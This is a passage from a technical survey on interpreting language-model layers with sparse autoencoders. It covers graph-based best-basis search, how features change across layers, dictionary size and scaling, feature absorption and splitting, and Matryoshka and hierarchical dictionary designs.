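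Two sensible criteria can also select different axes for the same data. Bénichou and Saito compare sparsity, which favours coefficients close to zero, with statistical independence, which favours coefficients that carry no information about one another. Their simplest case is a cloud of points spread evenly over a square. Axes parallel to the sides make the two coordinates independent. Rotating the axes 45 degrees, onto the diagonals, makes the coordinates sparser because more of their values are close to zero, and the data do not determine which choice is right.

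### From signals in time to signals on graphs

Sound samples are ordered in time, so a recording divides naturally into two halves. Many other measurements belong to the nodes of a network, which may not have an obvious division. *eGHWT* (Saito and Shao, 2021) uses the streets of Toronto as an example, with 2,275 intersections as nodes, 3,381 street segments as edges, and heavier weights on shorter segments. The traffic counts at the intersections are then a signal on this graph. Because the graph doesn't come with an obvious way to halve it, one has to build a tree before searching for a best basis.

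The Generalized Haar-Walsh Transform, which Irion and Saito introduced in 2014, builds a tree by repeatedly cutting the graph in two. Each cut uses the Fiedler vector, the eigenvector with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, here normalised by the total edge weight at each node. This vector assigns a number to every node, and strongly connected nodes tend to get similar numbers. Nodes with negative numbers go to one side and the rest go to the other, and the cutting continues until each piece is a single node. The transform then works back up the tree and combines neighbouring pieces through weighted sums and differences, much as the Haar filters do for neighbouring samples. On a line of $2^n$ equally spaced nodes, it reduces exactly to the classical Haar-Walsh transform.

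The resulting building blocks can be grouped in two ways. One grouping is by region, which corresponds to dividing time. The other is by how often a block oscillates, which corresponds to dividing frequency. The original algorithm searched each grouping separately and kept the cheaper result. Saito and Shao's extended version considers both kinds of split at every step. It adapts a rule that Thiele and Villemoes had proved for ordinary signals. If a set of building blocks $T$ can be divided by region into $L$ and $R$, or by oscillation into $D$ and $U$, then

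$$m_T = \min\{\, m_L+m_R,\;\; m_D+m_U \,\}.$$

This method again finds the global optimum through local comparisons, and again relies on an additive cost function. The number of available bases rises from about $1.5^N$ to more than $0.618\times1.84^N$. For 16 samples, there are more than 10,000 bases instead of 677, and the computation takes about as long as before.

Saito and Shao demonstrate the difference on six nodes in a line with the values $(2,-2,1,3,-1,-2)$. They score each basis by the sum of the absolute values of the signal's coefficients, where lower is better. The raw signal scores 11. Searching by region gives a basis that scores 8.28, searching by oscillation gives 7.84, and the extended search gives 7.45. The extended search can never do worse than the other two because it includes all of their options.

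On a graph, the tree is itself a modelling choice. The edge weights determine it without using the signal, so if strongly connected nodes don't tend to have related values, the search will return the best-scoring member of an unsuitable family. The method is also designed for undirected graphs.

### What the methods assume

These methods make four assumptions, which hold almost automatically for sound and images but would have to be established separately for a language model's layers.

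Wavelets and scale-space theory both rely on a scale axis. Time and distance have units, so "twice as coarse" has a definite meaning. Mallat's nested spaces are related by stretching, and Lindeberg's normalisation works because enlarging an image changes its derivatives in a known way. Without such an axis, some descriptions can still be coarser than others, but there is no rule for making measurements comparable across scales.

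In a tree of subspaces, the two children of a node must together cover exactly what the node covers. Every basis in the tree then describes the same signal completely, and the bases differ only in their score under the cost function. If the children left something out, a split could score better merely because it described less. The tree must also exist before the search begins, because the algorithm considers only the groupings in it.

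Comparing a node's cost with its children's assumes that the building blocks are orthogonal. When blocks overlap, they count some of the signal twice. For example, the signal $(1,1)$ has a sum of squares of 2, but its inner products with the unit vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ are 1 and $\sqrt2$, whose squares add up to 3. With overlapping blocks, the right coefficient for one block also depends on which others are in use, so a node no longer has a cost of its own. Scale-space theory doesn't need this assumption, because it never adds the levels back together.

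**An additive cost** allows the algorithm to settle each branch independently. It is probably the easiest of the four to relax, and Saito and Shao note that earlier work by Saito and Coifman shows how to do without it in principle. The comparison in step 3 would then have to evaluate the two children's coefficients jointly, and the proof that local choices give the lowest-cost basis overall would no longer apply.

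## Do different layers call for different resolutions?

In the Haar example, the uneven basis had the lowest cost because the averages and the differences had different structures. If a language model's layers all held features of the same breadth, there would be little reason to describe them at different resolutions.

The Dallas circuit suggested a common account in which early layers represent specific words, middle layers represent abstract concepts, and late layers represent the specific words the model may produce next. This account fits the first layer or two well. After that, a layer's depth is a poor guide to how abstract its representations are, and some apparent differences between layers come from the particular dictionaries researchers trained on them.

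### How much context neurons depend on

The finding in *ADAG* that eight preceding tokens explain Llama's neurons well only in the first three layers rests on a way of dividing a neuron's activation among the tokens of the text. If a neuron has activation $m$ on a prompt, and $x^{(i)}$ is the vector for token $i$, then the token's share of the activation is roughly

$$x^{(i)} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x^{(i)}} .$$

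For each neuron, Arora and colleagues calculated these shares on the 20 passages from 1,000 web documents where the neuron fired most strongly. After the first three layers, the eight tokens explained less and less of the firing.

Arora and colleagues also measured how far ahead neurons act. For every position in 100 documents, they computed each neuron's contribution to the logit of the actual next token and located the top contributor in each layer. In layer 0, the top contributor was on an earlier token more than half the time, but this was less common in later layers. An early neuron can therefore depend on a few words and still affect a prediction many words later, because attention heads carry its output forward.

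An analyst can therefore describe a neuron in the first three layers from a short snippet of text, but a snippet that short may mislead for deeper neurons. A neuron that depends on little context can still have a broad meaning. For example, a neuron that fires on any past-tense verb would depend on only one token and still be very general.

### Which layers have latents for single words?

Counting the latents that respond to only one word measures breadth more directly. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, did this for 3.9 million latents from existing dictionaries for six models. They looked at the 20 tokens that activated each latent most. They counted a latent as single-token if at least 60% of those tokens were the same complete word and the highest activation exceeded the second-highest by at least 30% of the highest value.

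In GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, 364 of about 295,000 latents met this test, and 91% of those were in layer 0. This strongly supports the first part of the common account, at least for this model. In Gemma 2 2B, single-token latents were spread more evenly across the layers.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether each latent had a counterpart in the next layer, defined as a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with its own. From layer 0 to layer 1, 86.8% of GPT-2's latents and 82.8% of Gemma's had none. From layer 1 to layer 2, the figures were 16.0% and 51.9%. In Gemma's later layers, fewer than 5% of latents lacked a counterpart. The threshold is generous, since two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.3 are about 73 degrees apart. A match is therefore weak evidence that two latents represent the same thing, but the lack of a match for most latents in layer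 0 is stronger evidence of a difference.

A second measure compares the 50 main directions of neighbouring dictionaries, scoring 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. It also shows a sharp break after layer 0, with scores of 0.26 for GPT-2 and 0.23 for Gemma. After that, GPT-2 stays above 0.9, while Gemma averages about 0.5 from layer 5 onwards. The two measures therefore give different results for how much Gemma's later layers change.

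GPT-2 still represents individual words after layer 0. Single-token latents scored 2.7 times as high as other latents on Cho and colleagues' measure of persistence across layers. They also matter throughout the network. When the researchers deleted one, the model's logit for that word fell by a statistically significant amount in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer and dictionary they tested. Early deletions disrupted the layers that followed, while late deletions changed the output directly. This fits the idea that word-level features help the model read its input in early layers and write its output in late ones.

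### Which dictionaries exist at which layers

To compare layers properly, we need dictionaries of several sizes at each layer. The largest public collections come from Google. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides them for five sizes of Gemma 3. The table gives the number of latents in the residual-stream SAEs in both collections.

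| Model | At every layer | At selected layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16k, 65k | 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19; four other sizes at layer 12 |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16k, 131k | 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31; four other sizes at layer 20 |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | none | 131k at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16k, 262k | 65k and 1M at four layers, 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through |

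Computing and storage demands are the obvious reason for the gaps. The 2024 collection took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk.

The best evidence about dictionary size comes from the middle of the network. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of six sizes, from 16k to 524k latents, after layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model. At layer 20, larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better for a given number of active latents, and their typical latent fired less often. They note that a larger dictionary may use its extra latents for common combinations of features it already had, and that nobody knows whether this makes it more or less useful. Without a similar range of sizes near the input or output, it is hard to tell whether latents split in the same way there.

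### Error and active latents by layer

Lieberum and colleagues plotted reconstruction quality for layers spaced through the two smaller Gemma 2 models and found that it varied smoothly with depth. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues give exact figures for Pythia-70m, a very small open model with six layers, in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2025). They trained one SAE per layer, each with 32,768 latents and 32 active at a time, and a single SAE of the same size on all layers together. In the table, "unexplained" is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, and the last column shows how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

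| Layer | Unexplained, layer's own SAE | Unexplained, layer 0's SAE | Unexplained, shared SAE | Rise in prediction loss, layer's own SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.380 | 0.112 | 0.254 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.634 | 0.121 | 0.542 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.660 | 0.104 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.676 | 0.137 | 0.369 |

(Lawson and colleagues left out the last layer because its activations represent only the prediction of the next token.)

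With identical settings, the SAE for layer 4 leaves twice as much variance unexplained as the SAE for layer 0. But replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions harms the model's predictions most at layer 2. So the layer that most needs a finer dictionary depends on whether we care about the activations or the predictions. The third column also shows how quickly a dictionary's fit worsens at later layers. The SAE for layer 0 misses more than a third of the variance at layer 1 and almost two thirds at layer 2.

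The number of active latents is harder to compare because researchers usually fix it in advance. McDougall and colleagues trained their single-layer SAEs toward target numbers, such as 10 or 100 active latents per token, and used the same targets at every layer, so counting the active latents would mostly recover the targets. Their multi-layer models are more informative because training can divide a shared total unevenly among layers. In these models, the number of active latents rose through the network and dropped near the end, although the paper gives no figures by layer.

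*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) found a similar pattern in four small versions of BERT, an older family of models that fill in missing words. Sparsity was highest in the initial word vectors, fell with depth, and rose again in the last layers.

Both results partly fit the common account, since the middle layers differ from the two ends. However, they suggest that an analyst needs more active latents in the middle, which isn't the same as needing broader ones. A middle layer may represent a specific word together with everything the model has inferred about its context, in which case a coarse dictionary there would lose a lot.

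### Where a larger dictionary helps most

Researchers at OpenAI had found that SAE error follows a simple scaling law, but they fitted it at only one layer of GPT-4. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted it separately at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope. For a dictionary with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, they model the error $L$ at layer $\ell$ as

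$$\log L_\ell = a_\ell + \beta_\ell \log n + \delta_\ell \log k + \gamma_\ell \log n \,\log k .$$

If we hold $k$ fixed, the error is proportional to $n^{-\alpha_\ell}$, where $\alpha_\ell = -(\beta_\ell + \gamma_\ell \log k)$. The exponent $\alpha_\ell$ measures how much a larger dictionary reduces the error at that layer. If it were 0.1 at one layer and 0.3 at another, making the dictionary four times as large would cut the error by 13% at the first and 34% at the second.

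Zaher and colleagues found that the exponent varies between layers and that depth alone does not reliably predict it. In both models, four measures of the activations' geometry predicted the exponent for layers left out of the fit, which depth failed to do. These measures include intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which nearby activations vary, and curvature, which is how far the activations bend away from a flat surface.

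Depth and geometry are correlated in a real model, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature they could set separately. Intrinsic dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. Earlier studies found that intrinsic dimension tends to peak in the middle layers of language models. If so, enlarging the dictionary helps least in those layers.

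The main weakness is that most layers had only two dictionary sizes, which is enough to fit a slope but not to tell whether the error is falling slowly or approaching a floor. Only six layers had enough sizes to estimate a floor, and those estimates followed the predicted order.

### How features persist, appear and vanish

An analyst with a separate dictionary at each layer has to work out which latents correspond across layers. Both Gemma Scope papers list this as an open problem. McDougall and colleagues ran into it when they tried to build multi-layer dictionaries by joining single-layer ones, because latents from different layers often represented more or less the same concept. They started at the earliest layer, chose latents, and then ruled out the most similar latents in later layers.

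Researchers have tried to avoid the matching problem by training one dictionary for several layers. The most direct version is the multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues, which is trained on activations from different layers as separate examples. Every layer uses the same latents, but each latent has its own activation at each layer, so we can see where it turns on and off. In Pythia-70m, the shared dictionary did almost as well as separate dictionaries for each layer, as the table shows.

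Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to turn on at some layer and stay on, since later layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it. To test this, they treated a latent's activations as a distribution over layers. If latent $j$ has activation $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, its weight at that layer is

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})} .$$

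The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent fires at only one layer. Suppose a latent fires only at layer 2 for "Dallas" and only at layer 8 for "Houston", with equal strength. Its variance is zero for each token, but over both tokens its mean layer is 5 and its variance is 9.

Real latents behaved much like this one. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance of a single latent was 54–88% of the total variance over all latents, depending on the model. But the variance for a single token was only about 1–10% of the latent's variance. Most latents fired at many layers across all tokens, but at few layers for any one token. This pattern stayed broadly the same after translating all layers into a common set of coordinates.

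The method may partly explain this result. The SAE keeps only the 32 strongest latents at each layer, so a latent can disappear because others grew stronger, even if its own strength hardly changed. Still, the result makes it risky to assign a concept to a fixed layer and choose that layer's resolution to suit it.

A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2024, makes persistence part of the design. It gives each latent a single activation for all the layers it covers, and a separate decoder direction for each layer:

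$$\hat{x}^{\ell} = b^{\ell} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\,\ell} .$$

Here $f_i$ is the shared activation of latent $i$, and $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is its direction at layer $\ell$. The direction can change from layer to layer and can shrink to zero where the feature is absent. McDougall and colleagues use a "weakly causal" version, in which each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. The dictionary therefore cannot use a later layer to explain an earlier one.

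Lawson and colleagues considered and rejected a design of this type. With one activation for all layers, an analyst can't plot how a feature's strength changes with depth, and the information at a token may differ too much between layers for one set of activations to describe it well. The public Gemma 3 crosscoders read only four layers, the first a quarter of the way through the model, so they also miss the early layers where Cho and colleagues found the sharpest change in other models.

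RouteSAE is a third design, which picks one layer for each token. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (a different group from the survey's), tested it on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. It works in four steps:

1. Add up the token's residual-stream activations from the layers between one quarter and three quarters of the way through the model.
2. Multiply the sum by a learned matrix to get a score for each layer, and convert the scores into probabilities.
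3. Take the activation from the most probable layer and multiply it by that probability.
4. Reconstruct the result with an SAE that all layers share.

With 64 active latents, RouteSAE produced 22.5% more interpretable latents than the baseline SAEs, and GPT-4o gave a sample of its latents a 22.3% higher interpretability score. The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a latent counted as interpretable if it fired above a fixed strength in at least four contexts. In a control experiment, a version that chose layers at random scored better than an SAE trained on one layer, and sometimes produced more interpretable latents than RouteSAE. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using several layers rather than from choosing the right one.

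In the same study, RouteSAE produced more than 4,000 interpretable latents, while a crosscoder produced about 200. The comparison is probably unfair to the crosscoder, because the researchers had to build it without official code and acknowledge that the cut-off for firing strength may not suit it.

A drawback of RouteSAE for circuit analysis is that it describes each token at only one layer. It can find a feature at a layer where that feature is prominent, but it can't follow the feature from one layer to the next.

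### Is a deeper feature more abstract?

RouteSAE's latents seem at first to support the common account. Its examples from shallow layers, which the paper calls low-level, include units of weight and words related to the Olympics. Its examples from deeper layers, which the paper calls high-level, include the pattern "more X than Y" and phrases about doing everything in one's power.

But these labels mostly describe how much text a feature depends on, which is different from how broad its concept is. "Low-level" refers to the meaning of single words, and "high-level" to patterns across a sentence or longer. A latent for units of weight is already fairly general because it covers both pounds and kilograms, while "more X than Y" is a particular grammatical construction. The neurons in *ADAG* differed in the same way, with deeper neurons depending more on context.

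RouteSAE also took input from only the middle half of the network. Within that half, it gave more weight to the shallowest and deepest layers, forming a U shape. This shows that both were useful for reconstruction, but not whether abstraction falls again close to the output.

The Dallas circuit has clearer exceptions to the common account. Llama has neurons for the general concept of a state as early as layer 0. The neuron that helps turn a state into its capital is in layer 23, where the account would lead us to expect features for particular output words. The "say Austin" neurons fit the account much better.

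Layer depth is therefore most useful for choosing a resolution near the start and end of the model. The first layer or two need latents for individual words, and the last few need latents for individual outputs. In the layers between, depth alone is a poor guide to how broad the features will be.

### Finer features or a finer dictionary?

Suppose an analyst studies Gemma 2 2B with the largest dictionary available at each layer, which has about 1 million latents at layer 5 and about 65,000 at layer 6. The analyst might find separate latents for Texas and Georgia at layer 5 but only a single latent for US states at layer 6, and conclude that the model generalises between the layers. The same result could appear even if both layers represented the same features, because the smaller dictionary may have had no room for the individual states.

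The training method can have a similar effect. Cho and colleagues found single-token latents 46 times as common in Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B as in the Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. The two models differ, so the dictionaries may not explain all of this gap. But a conversion step in the Llama dictionaries certainly contributes to it, because it changes the activation values used for the count. When they instead compared each latent's direction with the model's word vectors, they found 2,872 single-token latents in the Llama dictionaries. This method selects latents relative to others in the same layer, so its totals can't show which model has more, but the result does show that the near absence of such latents in the first count was misleading.

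Curved representations make the distinction even harder to draw. Some models represent cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, as points on a circle. An SAE has only straight directions, so it may cover the circle with several latents, each for a short arc. A larger dictionary could use more latents for shorter arcs, which would look like finer features even though the model's representation had not changed.

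The simplest check is to compare layers using dictionaries with the same size, training method and number of active latents, and then to vary the size at each layer. If one layer's latents stay narrower than another's at every size, the difference is more likely to come from the layer than from the dictionary. An analyst can also test for a distinction without a dictionary, using the supervised probes that Shi and colleagues describe in their survey of superposition. These test whether a property named in advance can be read from the activations. If a probe can tell Texas from Georgia at layer 6, then the layer holds that distinction whether or not its dictionary has latents for it. To show that the model uses the distinction, the analyst would still have to intervene on it and measure the change in behaviour.

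Dictionaries with identical settings may describe some layers of a model more accurately than others. In Pythia-70m, dictionaries with the same number of latents left twice as much unexplained at layer 4 as at layer 0, and in Gemma 2 the benefit of adding latents depended on the layer's geometry. An analyst therefore generally has to choose between giving every layer a dictionary of the same size and giving every layer the same error.

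## Can one dictionary hold both general and specific features?

The sparsity term in an ordinary SAE's loss favours descriptions with few active latents, even when those descriptions leave out a general feature that the model uses. A large dictionary therefore doesn't keep every latent of a small one and add narrower ones. It may have latents for Texas and Georgia but none for US states in general. An analyst who can't decide between a coarse dictionary and a fine one can't rely on the largest available to contain both kinds of latent and then use whichever suits the layer.

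### Splitting, absorption and composition

In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a general one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of characters. A larger dictionary instead had separate latents for letters, digits and encoded plain text within base64.

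Splitting a feature can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a Gemma Scope dictionary with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and an analyst who doesn't care about capitals can treat them as one.

Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent remains but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of several sizes on a four-layer model of children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. Its counterpart in the dictionary with 1,000 latents no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent fired on that name instead.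 An analyst who looked only at the examples that activated the general latent most strongly would still label it "female words", and might conclude from its failure to fire on "Lily" that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

Feature composition merges independent features into a single latent. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can cover these with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so that every picture is described by one active latent instead of two, but it then has no separate latent for "blue" or "square".

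### Why sparsity favours absorption

Two features are enough to work through an example of absorption. Let $f_1$ be the feature "starts with S" and $f_2$ the feature "is the word *short*", represented by perpendicular unit vectors. The word "short" always starts with S, so the activation is either $f_1$ alone or $f_1+f_2$. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both are active on "short".

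A different pair of latents also gives perfect reconstruction, with only one latent active at a time. The first fires on every S word except "short" and writes $f_1$. The second fires only on "short" and writes $f_1+f_2$. If "short" made up 20% of all S words (far more than in real text), the obvious dictionary would average $0.8\times1+0.2\times2=1.2$ active latents per S word, and the merged version would average 1.0.

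Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls all the way from the obvious solution to the merged one. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and set the latents' weights as follows:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $f_1-\delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| "Short" | $f_2$ | $f_2+\delta f_1$ |

On the word "short", the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

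$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2+\delta f_1) = f_1+f_2,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent is, the expected sum of activations is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}.$$

This falls by $p_{11}$ for each unit increase in $\delta$. Gradient descent will therefore keep increasing $\delta$ until absorption is complete.

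The proof omits the decoder-length factor that Templeton and colleagues include in their loss. Including this factor weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The merged direction $f_1+f_2$ has length $\sqrt2$, so in the 20% example merging still lowers the penalty from 1.2 to $0.8+0.2\sqrt2\approx1.08$.

Real features rarely form such a strict hierarchy. In one of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, the child feature appeared with its parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When the child was present, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00. An analyst could easily mistake this partial absorption for a weaker presence of the parent feature.

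Sparsity can also remove the specific features. *HiPACE* (2026) compares two ways to describe a family such as "fruit" when $k$ of its members are present. Let each active latent add $\lambda$ to the loss, and let each member differ from the family's shared direction by a residual of length $\alpha$. Separate latents for the members cost $\lambda k$. A single latent for the family costs $\lambda$, plus a squared error of $k\alpha^2$ for the residuals it leaves out. The family latent is therefore cheaper when

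$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and about 0.33 for four. *HiPACE* also calls this outcome absorption, although here the parent replaces the children. Which level disappears depends on the penalty, how the features occur together and the number of available latents.

### Absorption in trained dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using a word's first letter, a general feature whose correct value they knew for every case. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe to read the letter from the activation and checked whether the dictionary's first-letter latents fired wherever the probe succeeded.

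One dictionary for layer 3 has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe detects the initial S. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction overlaps with the probe's only about a fifth as much as the first latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's "starts with S" direction.

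Ablating the "short" latent had a far larger effect on the model's preference for the correct letter than ablating any other latent. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model relied on the part of the latent that carried the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested. It was less common in smaller dictionaries and in those with more active latents, but neither change removed it. They saw no obvious pattern by layer in Gemma 2 2B, so the absorption rate is no reason to prefer small dictionaries at some layers.

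That last result covers only layers 0 to 17. After layer 17, attention has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect and the method can't detect absorption. The counts are also probably too low, since the method counts a case only when the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent has taken over.

Because of absorption, a node missing from a circuit graph is weak evidence that the model skipped a step. A graph for a spelling question about "sun" might contain a "starts with S" node, while the graph for "short" contains only a node for the word itself. An analyst might infer that the model uses different steps to spell the two words, when the difference comes from the dictionary.

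*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to a loss that scores the sparsity of each activation separately. Such a loss doesn't require a latent to fire on every activation that contains its feature. Adding a term for consistency across samples reduced both problems without making reconstruction worse. Most other remedies change the dictionary's structure.

### Is there a correct dictionary size?

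Splitting and absorption may be signs that a dictionary is the wrong size, and that some other size would be right. Leask and colleagues tested this idea by asking whether SAEs find canonical units, which would be unique, complete (leaving nothing out) and atomic (not made of smaller units).

To test completeness, they moved latents between dictionaries of different sizes, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the latent holds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they instead treated a latent as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

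They applied this to eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The second-smallest had 1,536 latents, and 657 of them, including one that fired on "make sure", had no close match in the smallest, so the smallest dictionary was incomplete. Most of the others resembled latents that the smallest dictionary already had, and some resembled several at once, which suggests that they combine those latents.

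A second SAE was trained on the decoder directions of the first to test whether latents are atomic. This meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them to describe each of the first SAE's 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into units for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The last of these is what we would expect from absorption. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

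The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving 45% unexplained. The experiment doesn't show that the model itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts, since two directions may overlap only because their features tend to occur together. Still, the result is evidence against treating the latents of a large dictionary as the smallest units of meaning.

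Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and they advise trying several sizes for each task. They are unsure whether such a set exists at all. Their evidence comes from two small models, and they did not test dictionaries with millions of latents. Even so, it undermines the idea that each layer has one correct size for every behaviour. A criterion such as description length might still favour one size over another, but all the dictionaries being compared would be imperfect.

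### Matryoshka dictionaries

Training several dictionaries takes a lot of compute, and the analyst must then match latents across them. Bussmann and colleagues instead train one dictionary whose first latents must also work as a smaller dictionary on their own. They call it a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, after the nested Russian dolls.

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a list of increasing sizes. For each size $m$ in the list, the SAE reconstructs the activation from its first $m$ latents only, and the loss adds up all the errors:

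$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\lVert x-\Big(b^{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,W^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\Big)\Big\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

The last term, a standard addition, brings inactive latents back into use. In the main experiment, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so they have to be useful on a wide range of text. The last 34,816 contribute only to the reconstruction that uses all 65,536, so they can be specific.

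The "short" example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the nested sizes are 1 and 2, and the first latent is "starts with S". If that latent fires fully on "short", the smaller reconstruction is $f_1$, and its squared error is 1. If it doesn't fire, the smaller reconstruction is zero and the error is 2. In general, absorption of degree $\delta$ adds $\delta^2$ to the error on "short" and reduces the activity penalty by $\lambda\delta$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of activity. The loss is lowest at $\delta=\lambda/2$, so a small penalty leaves only slight absorption, whereas minimizing the ordinary loss would give $\delta=1$.

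For the large-model test, Bussmann and colleagues used 500 million tokens of text and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They set sparsity with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch. The number of active latents can then vary from token to token around a fixed average. Their results at an average of 40 active latents are as follows:

| Measure | Matryoshka | Ordinary BatchTopK |
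|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer, which seems acceptable for a tenfold drop in absorption. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into the model, it predicted text about as well with the Matryoshka dictionary as with the ordinary one, at least with larger numbers of active latents. The Matryoshka dictionary also did better in a test of whether latents isolate one concept. In this test, a classifier learns professions from data in which, for example, every nurse is a woman. The researchers then ablate the latents for gender to see whether the classifier stops relying on gender.

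The Matryoshka dictionary also reduced composition. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in its directions, compared with 55% for an ordinary dictionary of the same size. As dictionary size increased from 4k to 16k to 65k latents, the Matryoshka versions stayed level or improved on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse.

The large-model test, however, covered only layer 12, near the middle of a 26-layer network. Zaher and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger dictionary varies from layer to layer in this same model, so Bussmann and colleagues' results don't show whether layer 1 or layer 25 needs the same five sizes, or whether absorption would fall by the same amount there. The absorption figures also concern spelling, and a dictionary that keeps "starts with S" intact might still have gaps in a feature such as "harmful request".

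On small models trained to play chess and Othello, where the researchers could list the true features in advance, the Matryoshka dictionaries did about as well as the others, but somewhat worse when many latents were active. Bussmann and colleagues suggest this is partly because 150 active latents is a lot for a chess model with only 512 dimensions.

The number of nested sizes is a compromise between reducing absorption and keeping the reconstructions accurate and the latents interpretable. With three sizes instead of five, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better, but absorption rose. With ten, absorption was slightly lower than with five, but the latents were harder to interpret and the predictions were preserved less well. Giving the full dictionary more weight in the loss had much the same effect as using fewer sizes.

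In a smaller Matryoshka dictionary of 36,864 latents, an average of 32 were active on each token. Of these, 22 came from the first 2,304 latents and only three from the last 18,432. Most of the active latents are therefore in the dictionary's coarsest part, but an analyst who kept only that part would lose about ten per token.

### Which latents are parents?

A Matryoshka dictionary puts general latents before specific ones, but it doesn't record which specific latents belong to which general one. For the Dallas prompt, an analyst would have to work out separately that a latent for Texas refines a latent for US states.

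Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the relationship into the dictionary. They start from earlier evidence that language models represent a specific concept as a general direction plus a refinement, so that "corgi" is "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Their hierarchical SAE has a top-level dictionary, and each of its latents has a small dictionary of its own. The reconstruction is

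$$\hat{x}=\sum_{j\in\text{active}}\Big(z_j\,d_j+\Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}}x\big)\Big),$$

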